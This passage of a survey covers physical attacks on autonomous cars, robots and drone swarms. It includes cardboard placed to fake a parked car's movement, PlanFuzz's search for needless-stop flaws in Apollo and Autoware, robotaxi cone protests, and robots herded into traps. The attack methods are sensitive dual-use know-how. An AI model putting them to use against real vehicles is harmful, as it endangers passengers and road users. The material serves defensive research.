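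The damage a constrained attack does depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on two models, including with recordings from German roundabouts. When cars in those recordings could deviate by at most 0.25 metres, Trajectron++'s average error rose from 0.116 to 4.989 metres, while ADAPT's rose from 0.537 to 0.655 metres. A developer who compared the two only on ordinary roundabout traffic would therefore have picked the more vulnerable model. On the simulated left turns, the gap between the models was much smaller, and Trajectron++ remained more accurate even under attack.

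Averaging forecasts over 20 slightly jittered copies of the car's past trajectory helped in some cases. The most successful version, which also added jitter during training, reduced Trajectron++'s error under the roundabout attack to 0.487 metres, but it more than tripled the error on ordinary roundabout traffic, to 0.376 metres.

### A parked car that seems to pull out

All of these results come from recorded or simulated traffic. The first physical demonstration needs no precise driving because the attacking car is parked. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) place ordinary objects around the car so that a passing vehicle predicts the parked car will drive into the passing vehicle's path.

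The mistake begins in perception, when objects near the parked car add laser points that slightly shift or turn the box a LiDAR detector draws around it. As the autonomous vehicle approaches, the box changes from frame to frame, so the tracker records movement. The prediction module extends that movement into the vehicle's lane, and the planner reacts. Zhu and colleagues had used cardboard to make a parked car disappear from a laser scan, but in this attack the car stays visible and only seems to move.

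Placing the objects is difficult because the attacker does not know how fast the victim will drive, and speed affects which laser scans the victim has collected along the way. Lou and colleagues therefore choose one point on the road and try to make the forecast wrong when the victim reaches it. They first search for shifts of the box that would create a conflict at many speeds, then for places where an object would cause roughly those shifts. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the victim's models and must scan the site in advance.

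The road test used a parked Tesla Model 3 and two A3-sized sheets of cardboard. A test car with a LiDAR drove past at 5 or 10 kilometres per hour, with the Tesla on its left or right. An attempt counted as successful if the planned path changed by more than one metre on average. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, while cardboard in random places failed in all 10. In the published examples from these runs, the planned response was hard braking.

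Lou and colleagues recorded the test car's sensor data and then ran the driving software on the recordings, so the planner decided to brake hard but the car did not actually brake. The software used only LiDAR for perception, and a camera might have shown that the Tesla was parked. The speeds were also low, and a sudden stop at 10 kilometres per hour is unlikely to hurt anyone. The experiment does not show what would happen at city speeds.

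Small changes in position weakened the attack. When the researchers moved each sheet by 10 centimetres, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts, and at 30 centimetres in one of five. Turning the sheets by up to 30 degrees made no difference. When the test car drove a metre to the left or right of the expected line, the attack worked in five of ten attempts. Even when the attack succeeds, a victim that brakes at the chosen point may return to normal driving a moment later.

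Lou and colleagues report a "collision rate" of up to 63% on 100 recorded nuScenes scenes. This is the share of cases in which the parked car's forecast path crossed the victim's planned path, and no cars actually collided. With a smaller search, more than half of the victim's plans changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. When the victim used a forecasting model the attacker had not planned for, the highest rate was 31%.

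Like the earlier cardboard attack, this one leaves the sensor data accurate and the task unchanged, and it requires only that the victim keep driving. The false movement sometimes had the box reversing direction from one frame to the next. A check for turns that no car could make flagged 44.5% of the attacked scenes.

### How an observer infers a goal

Robotics researchers studied misleading movement before anyone attacked these neural networks. Anca Dragan, Rachel Holladay and Siddhartha Srinivasa, in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014), consider a robot that moves towards one of several goals while a person watches and tries to guess which. They assume that the observer expects efficient movement. If the robot started at S and is now at Q, the probability that the observer assigns to a goal G is

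P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + V(Q, G) − V(S, G)])

Here P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, and V is the lowest possible cost between two points. If cost means distance, the expression in square brackets is the detour, the extra distance the robot will have covered if it is going to G. A larger detour makes the goal less likely.

Suppose a robot could be heading for either of two doors that seemed equally likely at first. Its path so far would add half a metre to the shortest route to the left door and 2.5 metres to the shortest route to the right one. The odds in favour of the left door are then exp(2.5 − 0.5), or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

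A robot can use the same formula to choose a path that hides its goal. It can exaggerate its movement towards the wrong goal, keep the detours to both goals equal, or alternate between heading towards one goal and the other. Every step can be legitimate, because the robot never has to enter a forbidden area or give a false signal.

Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), ask how long a route can delay the correct guess. They call the place after which the observer considers the real goal the most likely the last deceptive point. Suppose the robot first heads for a decoy D and then takes the shortest route from there to its real goal R. By the formula above, the two goals are equally likely when the remaining distance to R is

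½ × [V(D, R) + V(S, R) − V(S, D)]

If the doors are 8 metres apart and equally far from the start, this distance is 4 metres. The robot can therefore hide its goal until it is halfway between the doors, but doing so makes its route longer.

This kind of deception can also work on people, so its success does not by itself show a weakness specific to software. An observer who considers both doors equally likely has made no mistake. In traffic, a planner fails only if it plans for one forecast when it could safely have planned for both.

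The formula also applies to the car that drifts 0.3 metres. Suppose the car travels 15 metres while drifting. The observer compares two goals 50 metres ahead of where the drift began, one in the car's own lane and one in the next. The drift adds less than half a centimetre to the shortest path to the first goal and about 3 centimetres to the shortest path to the second. An observer who judges by distance alone would barely change their mind, and would still slightly favour the car's own lane. If the formula also penalised straying from the middle of the lane, the drift would be stronger evidence of a lane change, as it probably is for human drivers. In this model, someone can see how much weight the drift receives and correct it. A neural network learns that weight from recorded traffic, where few drivers drift to mislead the car beside them.

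## Ordinary objects and behaviour that make cautious vehicles stop

In a semantic denial-of-service attack, the attacker arranges a harmless scene in which the planner's own rules make a driverless car stop needlessly. The attack can work even if the car detects every object around it and forecasts every movement correctly. Most of the attacks described so far, by contrast, made the victim misjudge something, such as a sign, a parked car or another driver's intentions. The name comes from the internet, where a denial-of-service attack floods a website with requests until nobody else can use it.

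### Why a correct picture can lead to a needless stop

Planners favour stopping because a crash costs far more than a delay. If p is the probability of a crash, C its cost and D the cost of stopping, then stopping is the better choice when

p × C > D

If a crash is a million times worse than a short delay, the car should stop whenever the risk of a crash exceeds one in a million. A planner's rules don't have to include this calculation, but they usually reflect the same preference for delays over crashes. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Too Afraid to Drive* that developers make planners as conservative as possible because one fatal crash can lead to lawsuits and ruin a company's reputation, even if the software was not mainly at fault.

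A needless stop does little harm unless it persists. If nothing in the scene changes, the planner applies the same rule to the same objects a moment later and the vehicle stays where it is, whereas a human driver would look again and edge forward.

The simplest example is the safety buffer, the minimum distance that a car must keep from an object beside it. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres on each side. If the buffer is 1 metre, a box just outside the lane stops the car. A planner that can shift the car within its lane would move it 25 centimetres away from the box and continue. A second box on the other side prevents this, because the two buffers leave only 1.5 metres for a 2-metre car, whereas a human driver would slow down and drive between the boxes.

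In general, let W be the width of the lane, w the width of the car and b the buffer. If the boxes lie g₁ and g₂ metres outside the lane, the planner treats the lane as blocked when

W − max(0, b − g₁) − max(0, b − g₂) < w

Yielding rules depend on other road users eventually moving. At a four-way stop, for example, a car waits for everyone who arrived earlier to go first. If its planner counts a parked bicycle as a waiting cyclist, the car will wait indefinitely.

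An autonomous car behind an unloading truck may have to wait for the lane to clear or pass in the oncoming lane. Its planner first checks that there is room to pass. If this check is too strict, the car stays behind the truck even when the oncoming lane is empty.

### How PlanFuzz finds needless stops

Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz, a fuzzing tool like AV-Fuzzer that searches for needlessly cautious rules instead of crashes. It tests the part of the planner that decides whether to drive on, stop or change lanes, before another part works out the exact path. It needs the source code, so it suits developers rather than roadside attackers.

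A program can easily recognize a crash. A needless stop is harder to recognize, because stopping for a box in the middle of the lane is correct. PlanFuzz therefore relies on planning invariants. Each one specifies a driving situation, a set of limits on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the planner should maintain as long as the objects stay within those limits. The invariant for following a lane is

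(H(x) for every object x in O) → not Stop

where O is the set of objects around the car and H(x) means that x gives the car no reason to stop. A static object, such as a box or a parked bicycle, must lie completely outside the lanes that the car plans to use. A vehicle must be following the car or driving where it does not affect the car's path. A pedestrian must be off the road and, if walking, must show no intention of entering the car's lanes.

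Wan and colleagues based these limits on common driving norms, such as the handbook rule that a vehicle should not block normal traffic. They wrote invariants for eight situations, including lane changes, junctions and parking. The limits are meant to guarantee that the task stays the same and can still be completed safely. Any violation of an invariant is therefore a failure of the first grade, since driving on would still have been correct.

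PlanFuzz first gives the added objects random types, sizes and positions. It then moves any object that breaks the limits to the nearest permitted place, so a box that landed in the lane ends up just outside it. It also gives vehicles and pedestrians speeds and paths that respect the limits. The planner receives the true position and size of every object, so a perception error cannot cause the stop.

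The search also needs a measure of how close each harmless scene comes to causing a stop. PlanFuzz takes this measure from the planner's code, because the planner's decision stays at "drive" until it switches to "stop" and so gives little indication of how close a scene came. The user marks the lines of code that order a stop, and the program traces the conditions that lead to them. During each test, it measures how far those conditions are from being met.

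Suppose the planner stops when the free width of the lane is less than the car's width of 2.1 metres. A box in one position leaves 2.6 metres free, and in another it leaves 2.2 metres. The car drives on in both cases, but the second is only 0.1 metres from a stop, so the search keeps that scene and varies it further. Each scene's full score adds numerical gaps like this one to a measure of how far the program's path through the code was from a stop command. A genetic algorithm like AV-Fuzzer's then creates new scenes from those with the lowest scores.

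### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested the planners in Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware 1.14.0, starting from 40 simulated drives. They found nine flaws. Seven were in both versions of Apollo, and they confirmed the same seven in Apollo 6.0, then the newest version.

| Situation | Planner | What triggers the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
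| Changing lanes | Apollo | A car following behind | Gives up the lane change and may never arrive |
| Borrowing a lane to pass a blockage | Apollo | A vehicle or object in front of the blocking vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Borrowing a lane to pass a blockage | Apollo | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
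| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Junction with a stop sign | Apollo | A bicycle parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

Only one of the nine flaws, in which an off-road object prevents Apollo from borrowing a lane, was probably an ordinary programming bug. The other eight came from overly cautious rules about distances or other road users' intentions.

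Apollo required a buffer of 0.4 metres on each side of the car, which it assumed was 2.11 metres wide, while Autoware required 1.2 metres. With a box at each edge of a 3.5-metre lane, Apollo's buffers leave 2.7 metres for the car, so it would drive on. In a narrow urban lane of 2.7 metres, they leave only 1.9 metres, and the car stops. Autoware's buffers leave only 1.1 metres even in the 3.5-metre lane.

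Wan and colleagues checked every flaw by hand and report no false positives, meaning that each stop violated an invariant. However, they wrote the invariants themselves and did not ask drivers to judge the scenes. Most of the nine flaws are hard to dispute. The standing pedestrian is less clear, because many drivers would wait briefly for someone standing beside a crossing, and the vehicle's mistake is that it waits forever.

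The flaws were also easy to find once the search had a suitable starting scene and stayed within the limits. From scenes already known to lead to the flaws, PlanFuzz's guided search took 46 seconds on average, while random placement within the same limits took 208 seconds. Most of that difference comes from Apollo's roadside-object flaw, without which the guided search was only about 2.4 times as fast. Random placement found all nine flaws, taking about 21 minutes on average for the hardest. A general-purpose testing tool with neither the limits nor the guidance found none in 24 hours. The definition of a needless stop seems to have mattered at least as much as the search method.

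### Case studies in simulation and on a recorded drive

Wan and colleagues then reproduced three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving software, repeating each case more than ten times. In the first case, Autoware approached cardboard boxes well outside its empty lane. It stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later, and its code would have kept it there indefinitely.

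In the second case, Apollo reached an empty four-way stop with bicycles parked off the road nearby. Its list of road users to wait for included any bicycle within 5 metres of the middle of a lane. Even motorway lanes are only about 3.6 metres wide, so the list could include bicycles that were not on the road. Apollo had time limits for such waits, but the test arrangement bypassed them.

The third case needed only a car driving close behind Apollo. When planning a lane change, Apollo treated any nearby vehicle within 2.5 metres of the middle of the target lane as occupying it. With most lane widths, the side of an ordinary car in the lane beside it is already that close, so Apollo abandoned the lane change although the target lane was empty, and it missed its route. The attacker could repeat this on every new route, but an impatient driver could also cause it by accident.

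For a physical test, the researchers marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park and placed a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. For safety, a person drove the test car past while its LiDAR recorded the scene. Autoware's perception and planning software then processed the recording, detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. The test shows that the flaw also occurs with real sensor data, but the car never braked by itself.

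Wan and colleagues could not test the planners that robotaxi companies use, but they describe a video in which a Waymo got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking its way and that nobody had placed as an attack. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspect a planning flaw, though Waymo had not published the cause. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team had to come.

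### Why smaller buffers are not a complete fix

A patch could remove the likely programming bug. The other eight flaws are harder to fix, because the same caution may prevent real collisions. A smaller buffer would let the car pass the boxes but would also bring it closer to a parked car whose door might open.

Wan and colleagues suggest buffers that change with the situation. A car needs less room at walking pace than at full speed, so it could slow down and pass the boxes with a smaller margin, as a human driver would. They left the design to future work because the right margin also depends on factors such as the vehicle's size and the road conditions. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements, such as objects placed on both sides of a narrow lane. But rubbish and bins can end up in such places by chance, and detecting them would not by itself get the car moving.

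Changing the yielding rules is at least as hard to get right. A limit on waiting time would get the car past a parked bicycle, but it could also make the car drive forward when a slow pedestrian finally starts to cross.

### Pedestrians who know that the car will yield

People can exploit a vehicle's caution without placing any objects. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which the pedestrian and the driver each want to go first but would rather wait than collide.

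A simplified calculation shows why the type of driver matters. Let q be the probability that the car fails to yield, B the benefit of crossing immediately and H the harm of being hit. Crossing pays if

(1 − q) × B > q × H

which is the same as q < B / (B + H). If being hit is 100,000 times worse than waiting, the pedestrian should cross only if the chance that the car fails to yield is below about 1 in 100,000. Some human drivers are drunk or looking at their phones, so pedestrians usually let cars go first even when they have the right of way. If a driverless car always yields, q is almost zero and there is little reason to wait.

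Millard-Ball adds in his own summary, Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, that the car must have enough time to see the pedestrian and brake, or it will hit them however cautious its software is. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out a second requirement from the paper, that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless. This may not be much of an obstacle today, since activists in San Francisco learned within days to spot robotaxis from 60 feet away.

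According to UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the paper, Millard-Ball sees a possible benefit in this result, because driverless cars could encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians. He also thinks slow progress through city traffic could hold back the cars' adoption. He predicts behaviour from incentives and does not measure how often people would take advantage of the cars' caution. Most people may wait out of politeness or habit, or because they don't trust the software.

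Human drivers also have an incentive to exploit the caution of self-driving cars. Wan and colleagues cite reports that Waymo's early cars struggled to pull away from stop signs because other drivers kept taking their turn. Another of their sources reports that Volvo planned to leave its first self-driving cars unmarked so that nobody would bully them.

A pedestrian who walks in front of a driverless car carries out a semantics-preserving attack only if the car keeps waiting when it could safely go, for example because someone is standing harmlessly on the pavement. While the pedestrian is in the road, the car has to stop, as a competent human driver would.

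### The freezing robot problem

A robot in a crowd can get stuck even if nobody is trying to exploit it. If it must avoid every place where a person might step, it may find no acceptable path through a busy corridor. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide meets two people in a corridor 4 metres wide. Each person is 0.5 metres wide and walks with their centre 1 metre from the nearest wall, which leaves 1.5 metres between them and 0.75 metres beside each wall. The robot cannot predict exactly where they will step, so it allows an extra 0.3 metres on each side of each person. This leaves 0.9 metres in the middle, and the robot can pass. If a more cautious designer doubles the allowance to 0.6 metres, only 0.3 metres remain in the middle and 0.15 metres beside each wall, so the robot stops.

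The allowance also tends to grow with the length of the forecast, because people's movements become harder to predict. A robot that plans several seconds ahead may therefore find no clear path even through a sparse crowd.

People often walk through such gaps because each of them makes a little room for the other. A robot that forecasts everyone's path without considering its own effect on them doesn't predict that they will make room for it. Better forecasts of each person alone don't fully solve the problem, because the robot still has to count on some cooperation. It may hit someone who doesn't notice it or refuses to move. An attacker could withhold that cooperation by walking slowly in the robot's way. Other approaching bodies can make a robot change direction instead of stopping.

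### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In summer 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two people running up to an empty car and setting a cone on it. The car turned on its flashing orange lights and stayed where it was. The group did this dozens of times.

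They were protesting against the use of the city as a testing ground, shortly before California regulators decided whether to let the two companies expand. Mission Local (2023) followed the group for a night and reported that its members tried to avoid cars with passengers, bus stops and the middle of junctions, but one car they tried to stop had a passenger inside. On its most successful night that week, the group stopped about ten cars. Regulators approved the expansion in August by three to one.

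It is unclear why the cones worked. Mission Local reported that the cars took them as signs of an emergency, but a Waymo spokesperson called this understanding of the technology incorrect. Neither company answered KQED's questions about it. Ziwen Wan told KQED that driverless cars can behave too conservatively, but his research was on open-source software, not these companies' cars.

Waymo called the protest vandalism and said it would notify the police. The activists said company teams could arrive within ten minutes to rescue a stopped car. Neither KQED nor Mission Local mentions a software change in response.

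The cones are a debatable example of a semantics-preserving attack. The cone is real, and the car still has the same trip to make. But a human driver would probably stop too, since a cone on the bonnet could slide off or block the view. The driver would then get out, remove it and drive on. A robotaxi has nobody to do that, so the incident may be due more to the missing driver than to a mistake in the planner.

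The protests could cause serious disruption even when they were meant as a joke. KQED reported that San Francisco's police and fire departments had counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations. These incidents did not depend on cones, but they show why a car that cannot move is a problem for more than its operator.

### Pranks and blockades in 2025 and 2026

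In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz had 50 people order Waymos to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at the same time. He called it the first "WAYMO DDOS" (Bedigan, 2025), after denial-of-service attacks that use many computers at once. Nobody took the rides, and each participant paid a $5 no-show charge (SFist, 2025). Waymo suspended rides in the immediate area until the next morning (Hong, 2026).

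The participants overloaded the booking system with orders they did not intend to use. Despite the name, this was not semantic denial of service against a planner, because fifty human taxi drivers sent to the same dead end would also have been in each other's way.

*Smart Cars for Not So Smart People* (Wilson, 2025) relays a single TikTok user's account of another case, in which a group in Austin stood around a Waymo, tried to get in and held it up for nearly 20 minutes. Someone then put a traffic cone in front of it, and police eventually moved the group away. The witness thought the group didn't understand how to book a ride, so it may have been a misunderstanding rather than an attack.

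A January 2026 case in San Francisco was clearly an attack, though its target was the passengers. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes and shouted at the three people inside for giving money to a robot. The car drove off only when he moved far enough away. Waymo's support staff had told the passengers to stay inside. World Journal's *自駕計程車遇抗議人士阻擋停住想駛離 乘客受困 Waymo卻沒司機*, a Chinese-language account, adds that the staff would not guide a car away while someone was beside it. Waymo called such cases rare.

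A taxi driver might have escaped, but it is unclear whether anyone could have done so without risking injury to the man or a bystander. The long stop may therefore have been correct. If the car had a safe way out and did not take it, the case would come much closer to semantic denial of service.

In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another passenger's Waymo and tried to open its doors. The passenger told reporters that he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and made him hand over his wallet or phone. A car that predictably stays still can trap its passengers, but that predictability may sometimes protect them.

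In Denver, police and Waymo link one man to at least 30 egg attacks on the company's cars in autumn 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that he stopped his own car in front of them and placed cones around them before throwing the eggs. Waymo took the cars out of service for cleaning and reported seven incidents to the police. Prosecutors first declined to file criminal charges because the eggs had caused no permanent damage, but later began collecting evidence of possible damage. Attack of the Fanboy puts the total cost at about $2,000 so far, while Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* puts it at $800 to $2,000 per car.

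The following table classifies these cases and adds two for comparison. Fortune (2025) reported that people smashed and burned several Waymos during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. That December, Waymos blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut, and the company paused its service, according to the Associated Press article *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026).

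| Case | What kind of act? | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Cones on bonnets, San Francisco, 2023 | Protest | Borderline, because a human might also stop but could remove the cone |
| 50 orders to one street, San Francisco, 2025 | Prank | No, because human taxi drivers would also have caused a jam |
| Group around a car, Austin, 2025 | Possibly a misunderstanding | No, because people and then a cone blocked the way |
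| Man beside a car, San Francisco, 2026 | Attack on passengers | Only if the car had a safe way out |
| Cones and eggs, Denver, 2026 | Attack on the cars | Doubtful, because another car also blocked the way |
| Burned cars, Los Angeles, 2025 | Vandalism during a protest | No, because the attackers destroyed the cars |
| Power cut, San Francisco, 2025 | None | No, because nobody did it to stop the cars |

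None of these cases clearly meets the definition. The PlanFuzz tests are better evidence for semantic denial of service, because they use only objects that leave the car a clear way forward. The public cases do show that people readily take advantage of a car that won't push past them, and that they don't need technical knowledge to do it.

Waymo's cars seem to have become less cautious in ordinary traffic. SFist describes the software as somewhat more aggressive than when the cars first appeared in San Francisco, but still very cautious around crosswalks when pedestrians are nearby. In Axios' *What it's like to ride a Waymo in Denver* (2026), a reporter found the car "surprisingly decisive". It crept forward at a stop sign to get a better view, and when another car left it stranded in a junction as the light turned red, it checked behind it and reversed. This was a single ride, and nobody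 was trying to obstruct the car.

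## Approaching bodies that steer robots, drone swarms and platoons

If a robot steers around people instead of stopping for them, anyone who approaches it can influence where it goes. Even if it perceives everything correctly and each dodge is sensible, it may end up somewhere it should not have gone. Vehicles that follow others have a similar weakness, because the vehicle in front influences their speed.

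### How a dodge becomes a turn

Suppose a delivery robot's software pulls it towards its goal at 1 metre per second. Someone approaches from the left, and the robot's avoidance rule adds 0.5 metres per second to the right. The robot moves in the combined direction, so it turns by

arctan(0.5 / 1) ≈ 27°

If the person keeps pace beside the robot for four seconds, the robot ends up 2 metres to the right of its route. Once the person leaves, only the pull of the goal acts on the robot, so it heads there again.

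In one classic method, the artificial potential field, the software treats obstacles as if they repelled the robot. The size of the push is

k × (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) × 1/ρ²

where ρ is the distance to the obstacle, ρ₀ is the distance at which the robot starts to react, and k sets the strength. Beyond ρ₀ there is no push. If ρ₀ is 2 metres and k is 1, a person 1 metre away produces the push of 0.5 metres per second in the example. At 1.5 metres the robot would turn by only about 4 degrees, and at 0.8 metres by about 50. The person can therefore choose the turn by choosing the distance.

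Other robots use the dynamic window approach. They simulate many short movements, score each one for progress towards the goal, clearance from obstacles and speed, and carry out the one with the best score. A nearby body lowers the score of any movement towards it, so the robot turns away even though the method has no explicit repulsive force.

### Leading a robot into a trap

*Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack in which one robot poses as an obstacle to drive another into a trap, such as a pothole, a cage or an area without radio reception. Presumably the victim must not detect the trap as an obstacle, or it would steer away from the trap too.

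The attacker has no access to the victim's software and does not know in advance how the victim moves. It records the victim's position at short intervals and can calculate speed, heading, acceleration and rate of turn from three consecutive positions.

The attacker then approaches from straight ahead until the victim turns, which reveals how far away the victim reacts to obstacles. It also approaches from each side to learn how wide an area the victim watches. The victim travels in a straight line towards its goal when nothing is in the way, so the attacker can estimate the goal from the point where several of these lines meet.

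To learn the avoidance rule, the attacker moves to random positions near the victim and records what the victim does next. It fits a function f to these examples by support vector regression, a standard method that works with modest amounts of data:

predicted velocity = f(attacker's position, victim's position, victim's last velocity)

The function predicts how the victim will react to a given attacker position. The attacker cannot simply run it backwards to find the position that causes a desired reaction, so at every step it uses the function to evaluate many reachable positions and chooses the one that should bring the victim closest to the trap. It also keeps a minimum distance from the victim to avoid a collision.

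Li and colleagues wrote two versions of the attack. One keeps the attacker close to the victim throughout and aims for the shortest path to the trap. The other, which they call "hands-off", lets the attacker stand still as long as the victim approaches the trap by itself. This version should be harder to notice, because an obstacle that stays beside a robot for a long time might trigger an alarm.

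In simulation, both versions brought the victim to the trap. For the same nearby trap, the victim travelled 5.52 metres after the continuous attack began and 6.56 metres under the hands-off attack. The comparison is rough because the paper's text and captions identify different kinds of robot as the victim in the hands-off run. A cruder attack that just kept pushing the victim to one side could not keep control because its prediction errors accumulated.

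An attacker cannot use every location to trap a robot that steers like a car. The attacker must stay on one side of the victim's direction of travel, with the trap and the goal on the other, because otherwise the pull of the goal works against the attack. A robot that can move sideways lacks this protection, but the attacker must be much faster than the robot to trap it.

Li and colleagues also assumed that the attacker measures everything without error and that the victim has no defence against this kind of attack. They reported individual simulated runs but no overall success rate. They published a later version in IEEE Transactions on Robotics in 2022 as *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance*. A summary on the first author's website, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots*, mentions real-life experiments as well as simulations but gives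 no figures for either.

The attack is hard to assess with a test that compares single actions. A human courier would also step aside for someone in the way, so each dodge may be correct. The failure appears only over the whole trip, because a person would eventually notice the pattern and stop or go around the other side. In a robot that accounts only for the current obstacle, nothing triggers either response.

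In *White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks to Obstacle Avoidance in Mobile Robots*, Rano and Christensen present two methods for finding attacks of this kind, in which one robot interferes with another's obstacle avoidance.

### Extra drones near a swarm

When one drone in a swarm dodges, its neighbours may move too, because swarm members avoid and follow one another. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that flies extra drones near a simulated swarm to expose flaws in its coordination. The attacker knows the swarm's mission and algorithm but cannot tamper with its drones. It avoids colliding with them, because it would lose an attack drone in each collision.

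An attack drone can push a swarm member back against its direction of flight, chase it, fly between two members to divide the group, or herd the swarm from its edge. The mission fails if it takes roughly twice as long as usual, or if a member hits another member or an outside object. Collisions with the attack drone do not count as failures, and the attacker may not block the destination.

SwarmFlawFinder is a fuzzing tool, like AV-Fuzzer and PlanFuzz, and needs some way to tell whether a test has produced new behaviour. Code coverage, the usual measure, is little help because a swarm runs nearly the same code in every test. Jung and colleagues instead measure how much each object influences each drone. They rerun a moment of the mission with one object removed and record how far the drone's position changes. The influence of object i is its share of the total change:

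influence of i = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

If removing the attack drone shifts a member by 60 centimetres, removing an obstacle shifts it by 30 and removing the leader shifts it by 10, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The program compares these shares over the whole mission with those from earlier tests. It tries a small variation of the same attack if the pattern is new and makes a larger change if it is familiar.

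The researchers found 46 published swarm algorithms with source code. Of the 26 they could run, only 4 involved real cooperation and allowed outside objects. The program tested each of these 4 for 24 hours and found 42 distinct failures.

| Algorithm | Task | Crashes between members | Crashes into other objects | Stuck | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | Fly to a destination together | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
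| SocraticSwarm | Search an area | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Sciadro | Search for scattered targets | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pietro's algorithm | Search and rescue | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In one Adaptive Swarm mission, four drones carry an object on strings. The leader adds up a pull towards the goal, a push away from the attack drone and a push away from a moving obstacle. If the attack drone pushes it north at 0.8 metres per second and the obstacle, which is to the north, pushes it south at 0.3, the leader still moves north at 0.5 metres per second, towards the obstacle. In the test the leader crashed, although the swarm could avoid the same obstacle without the attack drone.

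In Adaptive Swarm, the leader drone had no code for avoiding its followers because the developers expected it to always fly ahead of them. When an attack drone pushed the leader back towards a follower, the follower hit a wall.

A third flaw in the same algorithm was that it measured progress by the average position of all the drones. If three drones advance 4 metres and one is stuck, the swarm appears to have advanced 3. An attack drone chased one follower into another's path, which left the second follower stuck behind a wall. The leader flew on until the whole swarm could make no more progress.

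Jung and colleagues reproduced all three failures with real drones in a laboratory, so the flaws are not products of the simulator. However, all three flights used Adaptive Swarm, so they do not show whether the results extend to commercial swarms or outdoor conditions.

The developers confirmed all 42 failures, which Jung and colleagues traced to 15 root causes. Some are ordinary bugs, such as SocraticSwarm assigning a task to a drone that had crashed and then waiting for it indefinitely. The conflict between several pushes is harder to remove because it comes from the potential-field method itself. Jung and colleagues made the drones react to obstacles from further away, but this conflicted with another fix, so they had to find a compromise by hand. With every fix installed, the average overhead ranged from 2.2% for Sciadro to 11.4% for Adaptive Swarm.

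The guided search found about 26% more failures than random testing in the same time. Random testing improved when confined to the area the guided search had explored, but it still missed three root causes that depended on precise timing. A real attacker without a simulator to rehearse in might miss them too.

*RSFuzz* (2024) also uses attack drones that interfere without contact. It guides the search with a measure of swarm robustness, based on rules that the swarm's behaviour should satisfy.

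### False neighbours and real ones

An attacker can also exploit the links between robots by falsifying data. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) forge the satellite-navigation signal of one swarm member, which indirectly makes other members veer off course. This is not a semantics-preserving attack, because the signal is forged, but the error spreads through the swarm in a similar way because the other drones respond to a neighbour that is off course.

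*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes Raven, a tool that injects small amounts of false data into the collision-avoidance software of mobile robots. The researchers tested it in two simulators and on small Crazyflie drones. A single injection could push robots off course or make them collide, and the tests revealed five design flaws in the avoidance algorithms ORCA and GLAS.

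With ORCA, a real neighbour could also cause trouble because the algorithm assumes that two robots on a collision course will each make half the correction. Suppose they need to change their relative sideways speed by 0.6 metres per second. The victim changes its own by 0.3 and relies on the other robot to do the same. If the other robot does nothing, the victim calculates that it still needs 0.3, makes half of that correction, and repeats the process until it has made nearly the whole correction. A robot that never gives way can therefore take its preferred path.

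A physical attacker is more constrained than Raven because it has to move to each position, whereas Raven can fake positions with false data. Raven's results therefore show that the algorithms are fragile, but not that a physical robot could exploit the same flaws. Many warehouse robots may also be harder to herd because they stop for obstacles instead of steering around them, though stopping leaves them open to semantic denial of service.

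### Speed changes that grow along a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that automatically follow one another at short distances, mainly to save fuel and road space. If the car in front slows slightly, the next car has to respond, and its response becomes a disturbance for the car behind. Let g be the factor by which each vehicle multiplies a speed oscillation of size A. After n vehicles, its size is

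A × gⁿ

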